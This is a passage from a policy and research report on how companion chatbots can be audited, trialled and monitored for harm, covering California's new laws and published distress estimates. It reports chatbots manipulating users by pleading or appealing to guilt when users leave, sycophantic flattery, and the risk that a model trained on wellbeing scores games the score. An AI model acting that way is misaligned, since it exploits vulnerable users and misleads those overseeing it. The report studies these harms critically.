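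An auditor who compared the app with the maker's own rules would pass it if those rules let characters express sadness. An auditor with an outside standard, such as a ban on appeals to guilt, could open accounts, leave them inactive for three days and flag the message when it arrived. But this auditor would not learn whether anyone at the company had considered an alternative.

In a decision audit, the auditor examines how the company made its choices, including its objectives, launch metrics, experiments and rejected alternatives. This auditor would find the table showing that the lonely message brought back 2,000 more people than the message about a new feature, but also led 2,000 more to mute the character. The launch rule did not count mutes. In a product liability case, an injured user could cite the message about a new feature as a reasonable alternative design.

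The documented cases differ in which audits could have exposed them.

| Case | Audit against the maker's rules | Audit against an outside standard | Decision audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rule allowing false medical information | No, because the rules permitted it | Yes, if the auditor asked medical questions | Yes, from the document and its approvals |
| The flattering GPT-4o update | Yes, because the Model Spec forbids sycophancy | Yes | Yes, including the testers' doubts |
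| Companions that plead when users leave | Only if the rules forbid pleading | Yes, as De Freitas and colleagues showed | Only if staff chose the behaviour or measured it |

An audit of design decisions can fail to reveal that a companion chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye. If the character learned to plead from romantic fiction, there may be no record of a decision. The auditor could still report that the company had never measured how its characters respond to a goodbye, but would need an outside test to learn that they plead.

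The audits also need different kinds of access. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so anyone with an account can compare ChatGPT with it. People outside Meta could not check its chatbots against its detailed content standards until Reuters obtained them. An audit against an outside standard needs only an ordinary account, which may be better than developer access.

A decision auditor needs experiment records, launch approvals and permission to question staff. Launch approvals alone might not be enough, because staff may raise concerns elsewhere, as some at OpenAI reportedly did on Slack before the GPT-4o update. Getting this access takes time. Rismani and colleagues chose projects partly because they could work closely with the developers. For the insulin system, the lead author met researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with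 15 people.

### Audits of chatbots so far

Several research teams have audited chatbots from outside, using standards that the makers did not write. De Freitas and colleagues did this in their test of goodbyes. Weilnhammer and colleagues had their judge model grade mental health risk instead of checking for breaches of a company's policy. The 13 measures they focused on included emotionally manipulative language, sycophancy and encouraging dependence, all of which a maker's rules might allow.

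Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with simulated users from high-risk groups. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, but they frequently mirrored or normalised what these users said about self-harm, disordered eating and violent fantasies. This may have been a malfunction, in which a safeguard failed to detect a dangerous subject, or it may have been the result of developers training the character to respond warmly to whatever a user brings up. An auditor would need Replika's training objectives to tell which.

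Until recently, outside auditors could not easily compare products either. Liao and colleagues say that before their study, no one had used a reproducible quantitative framework to compare the safety of released companion products under identical conditions. They also note growing official interest, including a study of young people's chatbot use that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began in July 2026.

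Some companies have explained their design decisions, either voluntarily or because they were required to. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 order to Meta and six other companies covers part of what an auditor of those decisions would want to know. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update are unusually informative, but the company chose what to include.

### California's audit requirement

California will require audits of some companion chatbots under Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027 and most of the new duties begin that July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026), so there are no audits under it yet. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general assistants.

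The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that allow children to use their chatbots to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must cover the chatbot's design as well as its operation, and summarise any evaluations of harms, including severe and foreseeable psychological harm. Operators must justify relying only on public benchmarks, and must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find.

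An independent auditor then examines the operator's internal controls, processes and systems. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the auditor reports whether the operator has established and followed policies and practices to comply with the law. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

This is mainly an audit against an outside standard, but the standard directly addresses several designs that keep people talking. Push notifications to children must be off unless a parent turns them on. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. If the app sent the lonely message to a 15-year-old, an auditor could therefore object without proving that the message had hurt anyone.

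The law protects adults much less. An operator that keeps children out must check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids most of the other duties. The risk assessment also does not have to include launch metrics or rejected designs, so an auditor could confirm that a company had turned off notifications for children without ever seeing the experiment that gave the company a reason to send them.

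An earlier draft came closer to a decision audit in its definition of sycophancy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June version, quotes the definition as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". To establish the purpose, an auditor would have had to examine why the company trained the chatbot as it did. The final law instead refers to praise or flattery out of proportion to the context, which an auditor can judge from a transcript. This is easier to enforce but gives auditors less reason to look at the training rewards.

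The June draft would also have sent every audit report to the Attorney General, who could have shared reports with researchers under confidentiality agreements. Under the enacted law, the Attorney General can request a report for cause and must keep it confidential.

OpenAI had supported audits of this general kind. In January 2026, it and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that would have required independent audits of compliance with child safety rules and submission of the reports to the state. They halted the campaign after child safety advocates and other groups criticised it and argued for using the normal legislative process instead.

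California also passed broader laws on AI auditing that September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that they create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. The governor's office called the laws the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

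### Objections to audits

An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to be lenient. California's threat of a perjury charge should discourage outright lies, but it does little about an auditor who truthfully answers easy questions. The legislative analysis *SB 1119* describes an earlier version of the bill that directed the Attorney General to set standards for auditors' independence and eligibility. Having a regulator choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company would be a stronger remedy. Academic auditors avoid the conflict when they work without the company's money, but they can usually examine only the product.

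Auditors, like testers, may judge a company by its own criteria. Adam's Law partly avoids this by listing forbidden behaviour in the statute. However, phrases such as "reasonable measures" leave companies to write much of the detail, so an auditor could end up checking only whether a company had followed its own written rules.

Companies can reasonably say that their training methods and experiments are trade secrets. Auditors can address most of this concern by reading the records on the company's premises and publishing only their conclusions. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* describes most companion safety measures as proprietary, with little or no public information about their design or performance. But if audit reports are confidential too, parents cannot use them to compare products. California's Attorney General may also need to see a report to find the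 problem that would justify requesting it, although complaints and incident reports could supply other grounds.

The disagreement over what counts as harm is harder to resolve. Some users would be pleased to hear that their character had missed them, and an auditor has no authority to tell them they are wrong. PHASE encourages analysts to record such conflicts between people's values but does not settle them. California's legislature has settled some of these conflicts by law for children. For adults, a decision auditor could at least report facts that both sides would accept and leave readers to judge the company's decision. For example, the auditor could report that the company chose a message with guilt that brought back 9% of users over one without guilt that brought back 7%.

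Business groups also object to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the June draft overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would cost startups disproportionately. By one estimate in the legislative analysis, more than 100 companion apps are in use worldwide, and many of their makers are presumably small. The final law lets an operator use one risk assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, or reuse a similar assessment written for another law. This helps a company with several products more than a startup with one. Auditors could also limit costs by examining only the decisions most likely to matter, such as changes to the launch metrics.

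Audits might also lead staff to write less down. A team that expects an outsider to read its experiment results may stop recording how many users mute a character. Lawsuits can create the same incentive. The best answer is probably to specify a few harms that companies must measure and treat a missing measurement as a failed audit. California's risk assessment is a step in this direction, since an operator has to describe how it evaluated each kind of harm.

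### Disclosure in court

A lawsuit can uncover much of what a decision audit would. A court can order a company to hand over experiment results, internal messages and launch approvals, and lawyers can question their authors under oath. No voluntary auditor has comparable powers. But a court gets involved only after someone claims an injury, and the parties may settle before the records become public. An auditor who saw the company's experiment before release could object while the product team could still use the plainer messages.

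## User trials and monitoring after release

An auditor or a court can obtain only the measurements a company has made. If nobody at a companion app has checked whether users sleep worse when a character pleads with them to stay, the launch records won't contain the answer. Transcripts won't either, because the character may write the same words to someone who logs off as to someone who stays up until three. Researchers have to measure the effect on users, for example by giving a random half of them a character that doesn't plead. If that half sleeps longer than the rest, the pleading does harm, even if the company's rules allow it.

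Some harms also appear only as a pattern over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Google-led team, describes a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation may be curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks may point to a more serious problem, even though the amount of text is similar. In the weekly case, a tester who scored each conversation separately would see ten minor events.

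### What researchers must decide first

The choice of outcome matters because loneliness, dependence, sleep and time with friends can change in different directions. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly, but mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Researchers who chose an outcome after seeing such results could pick the one that suited them, so careful researchers register their choice in advance.

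They should also check people's reports of their behavior against records of it. Two weeks after that experiment, people who had gone without AI for a fortnight reported using it much less than the control group did. But usage records from the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups.

The result also depends on what the companion is compared with. De Freitas describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships relative to the games, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the games were more habit-forming. A companion could still be more habit-forming than reading a book. Removing the pleas from a character would test only the effect of the pleas. To learn whether companions themselves do harm, researchers need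 to know what people would do instead of using them.

The study also has to last long enough to detect delayed effects. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, but the difference became significant only at a follow-up two weeks after the experiment ended.

Finally, researchers have to decide which vulnerable groups to study. If pleading makes 2% of users lose an hour's sleep a night and doesn't affect anyone else, the average loss across all users is only 72 seconds. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation. By some estimates, they make up 5% to 15% of the population. Researchers need to recruit enough of them from the start. If researchers search 20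 unrelated subgroups afterwards, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one harmful effect that isn't real.

### Trials, field studies and simulated users

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to study long-term use.

| Method | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Can show that a design caused a change | Usually lasts weeks; people drop out or behave differently under observation |
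| Field study | Covers ordinary use by many kinds of people | Cannot establish cause; chatbot makers hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Exposes nobody to harm | Long simulations become unrealistic; cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data |

In *Living with AI Companions*, a field study much longer than the companion trials, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to confide in them more. Heavier social use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with slightly lower wellbeing.

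This is consistent with chatbots replacing human company but doesn't establish that they do. The researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start but measured time with other people only in the second survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might then have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot.

Simulated users can behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 language models playing users. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the real people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users imitated even Americans poorly, though language models might be expected to imitate them best.

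*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments that randomly assign simulated users to different chatbots can still be confounded, as observational studies are. For example, a model told to play someone whose companion chatbot pleads with them may also portray a lonelier person. The experiment would then compare different users as well as different chatbot designs.

The three methods work best together. Researchers can use simulations to look for worrying behaviour, trials to test whether it changes people's lives, and field data to learn how common it is in ordinary use.

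### When participants drop out

Zhang and colleagues lost 62.9% of their participants between the two surveys, largely because many had stopped using the website where they were recruited. Heavier chatbot users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but the correction cannot fully account for differences they did not measure.

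In another study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), the most sceptical or disengaged users tended to drop out, which may have exaggerated the effects of attachment. So dropout can make a companion look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Dropout can hide harm even in a randomised trial. Suppose 1,000 people use a character that pleads and 1,000 use one that doesn't. The first makes 100 people dependent and the second 50. Sixty of the 100 are too absorbed to answer the final survey, as are ten of the 50. The researchers then count 40 dependent people in each group and conclude that pleading makes no difference.

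Zhao and colleagues also had uneven dropout. About 14% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks missed the final survey, compared with 26% of those who gave it up for one day. The bonus for abstaining may explain some of this difference, because it was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

Participants may also stay in a trial without following its instructions. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 19% had used AI when they were supposed to abstain. Researchers usually count these people in their original group, because people who follow the instructions may differ from those who don't. This keeps the comparison fair, but it tends to underestimate the effect of giving up AI completely.

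### Observation, short trials and replaced models

People who know that researchers will read their chats may confide less, or use the chatbot on a schedule they would not choose. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Zhao and colleagues had their control group give up AI for a day partly to reduce such guessing, since both groups then had some experience of abstaining.

Most companion trials last about a month or less, which is too short to detect a dependence that takes a year to develop. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from giving up AI. Early adopters may differ from other people in many ways, but this result is a reason to study established users as well as new ones.

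Chatbot makers often replace a model before researchers publish their results. Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, and OpenAI has since removed it from ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues collected their data over about 20 months and could not tell how Character.AI had changed its models or rules in that time.

Researchers can keep their results relevant for longer by testing a feature instead of a product, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking. A finding that pleading makes people lose sleep would be relevant to any character that pleads, although a more persuasive model might make them lose more. A company could also keep an old version running for a consenting group until a trial ended, unless serious harm appeared first.

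### Exposing people to a suspected harm

A researcher who suspects that pleading makes people dependent can't simply give 1,000 lonely people a character that pleads. A university ethics board would weigh the risk and would probably insist on excluding anyone in crisis. Researchers would then learn little about the people most at risk.

One solution is to remove the suspected cause. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block 36 AI services that their participants could already use. Similarly, researchers could recruit people who already talk to a character that pleads and give half of them a version that doesn't. This has risks, because users can grieve when a character changes, as many did when Replika removed erotic role-play. The researchers would still need participants' consent, a rule for stopping the trial early and help for anyone who got worse.

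Companies face much weaker constraints than universities. A university team needs approval to show a clingy character to 1,000 consenting adults, but a company may show it to millions in an ordinary A/B test. Loosening the rules for universities would be a poor answer, but a company already running such a test could ask a sample of users in both groups about their sleep and friendships. This would add little risk and make the test far more informative.

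### Signs of distress in live use

A maker can also monitor conversations after release. Staff decide which signs of trouble matter, a program searches for them, and people review some of the results. This finds only the problems staff chose to look for. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation in early 2025, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place on its product.

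Later that year, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

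ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. Some users showed more than one sign. OpenAI had written, with advice from clinicians, detailed guides to each kind of distress, and had analysed a sample of conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) notes that developers have relied on language models for this kind of analysis and that these tools are imperfect.

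OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers a lot. For example, if 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the program finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.07% of users, and nearly three-quarters of those would be false alarms. The program would also flag 0.07% if the true figure were 0.14% and it missed half the real cases but raised no false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, but did not publish error rates with its estimates.

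The yearly total is also hard to estimate from a weekly figure. It could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show signs every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week.

The estimates do not show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. Some people would have become ill without it, and others may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. When OpenAI replaces a model, it could learn more by giving the new one to a random half of users first and comparing how many people in each half develop new signs of distress.

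The drop in substandard replies after OpenAI's October update is good evidence that malfunctions declined, but OpenAI did not report whether fewer users became ill or dependent.

### Newer figures

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had, according to their notes, worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in three.

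Bergson and colleagues see their figure as consistent with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs in a single week, whatever the cause. The hospital figure covers more than three years and is probably too low, because it depends on a clinician having asked about chatbots and recorded the answer. Of the 28 hospital cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was unusually sycophantic, but chatbots also gained many users and much more press attention in the same period. Like OpenAI's estimates, the hospital records cannot establish cause.

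Anthropic, which makes Claude, helped to produce more recent figures. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives rates of one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs about reality and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. These figures cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because they count conversations instead of people and cover different problems. They also describe potential, not confirmed, harm.

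Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, according to The Decoder. A company that relied on ratings to monitor its chatbot could therefore mistake some of these conversations for its best.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) does not update OpenAI's estimates, but it describes a way to monitor risk across separate chats. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a serious concern arises. In internal tests on the default model, this improved the rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, so they would not reveal that someone was slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot.

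Mitchell and colleagues would go further and train models on measures of users' long-term wellbeing. This could bring the models' actual objective closer to what users need. But developers would need a separate measure to check the result, since a model might learn to improve the score without helping anyone. A program that estimates wellbeing from chats can also miss people who never mention how they feel.

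### What drug safety can offer

Before regulators approve a drug, its maker tests it in trials of increasing size. After approval, doctors and patients report suspected side effects. Researchers then investigate the most worrying reports, often by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report suspected side effects of medicines, to cover mental health harms from AI. The scheme suits harms from chatbots working as designed because people report what happened to the patient and don't have to show that the product was faulty. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* similarly calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and relatives.

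*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental health harm, 95 from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Many described delusional beliefs, intensive chatbot use and a chatbot that seemed to validate the beliefs. Researchers can use such accounts to discover dangers that nobody thought to test for, but not to estimate how common they are, because the respondents chose to take part.

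Unlike a drug, a general chatbot needs no medical approval before release. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that by May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. Still, in a survey it cites, 32% of American adults had used general chatbots for health advice by December 2025, twice the share in 2024.

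Drugs stay much the same from year to year, but makers continually update language models, whose behaviour also depends on the conversation. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* points out that monitoring methods for medical devices would need to change to account for this. At a minimum, a report would have to record the date, the product and, if possible, the model version.

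Outsiders also seldom know how many people a chatbot has reached. Suppose a register receives 100 reports about one companion app and 20 about another. If the first has 100 million users and the second has one million, the second has 20 times as many reports per user. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) announced new aggregate data on ChatGPT use, which is a useful step. To estimate risk properly, researchers would need to know how many people of each age used each version and for how long, and to allow for the many harms that nobody reports.

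Chatbot makers can often see exactly what each user received and when, which gives them an advantage over drug companies. But chat logs are among the most private records people create, and they may contain secrets about relatives and friends who never consented. Investigating a report of harm properly could mean linking these logs to medical records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend techniques that let researchers study patterns without collecting everyone's raw conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* calls for companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through secure databases.

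The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish counts of users by age, version and hours of use, which they could do without releasing any conversations. These counts would make every other source of evidence more useful.

### Duties now in force

No law described here creates a full equivalent of drug safety monitoring for chatbots, but several contain parts of one.

| Rule | What makers must monitor or report | Timing |
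|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts among users, and yearly counts of referrals to crisis services | In force since January 2026; reports from July 2027 |
| New York's AI companion law | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, without a yearly public report | In force since November 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Duty in force since August 2025 |
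| US Federal Trade Commission orders | Answers to questions about testing, monitoring and revenue | Issued in September 2025 |

California's SB 243 requires makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report their procedures and the number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports (Health Law Advisor). The law also lets people sue if a breach injures them (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but according to Daily Journal, the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

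The number of crisis referrals is a poor measure of harm. If an app reports 5,000 one year and 10,000 the next, more users may have been in crisis, or the company may have improved its detection. A character that made people dependent without discussing suicide would not add to the count. An earlier version of the bill addressed harm by design more directly. It would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive use, according to a California Legislature analysis.

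Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the laws for children California adopted in September 2026 also limit chatbot sessions. To study the effects of these limits, researchers could compare Californian teenagers, before and after the limits begin, with teenagers in states that have none. They could do this without exposing anyone to a design they suspect is harmful.

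New York's law requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Like SB 243, the law focuses on an acute danger and does not require companies to measure dependence.

Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models applies only to makers of models that pose a "systemic risk", mainly the most powerful ones. A companion app that runs on a small model could fall outside this duty. The Act's rules on monitoring high-risk systems after release cover listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and would not normally cover a companion chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) lists duties to evaluate general-purpose systems and track serious incidents, while *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional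 Lives* describes commercial chatbots as unregulated under the Act, which is too sweeping.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is broad enough to cover harm from a chatbot working as designed, because it includes incidents as well as malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health. But the maker still has to learn of the harm and connect it to the model, which may be difficult if the user talked to a companion app that another company built.

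In its orders, the Federal Trade Commission asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they measure and monitor harm before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. The Commission used a power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The questions address harm by design more directly than a count of crisis referrals does. But the orders do not set up continuous monitoring, and a company that had never measured how its characters affect users' sleep or friendships could truthfully answer that it had not.
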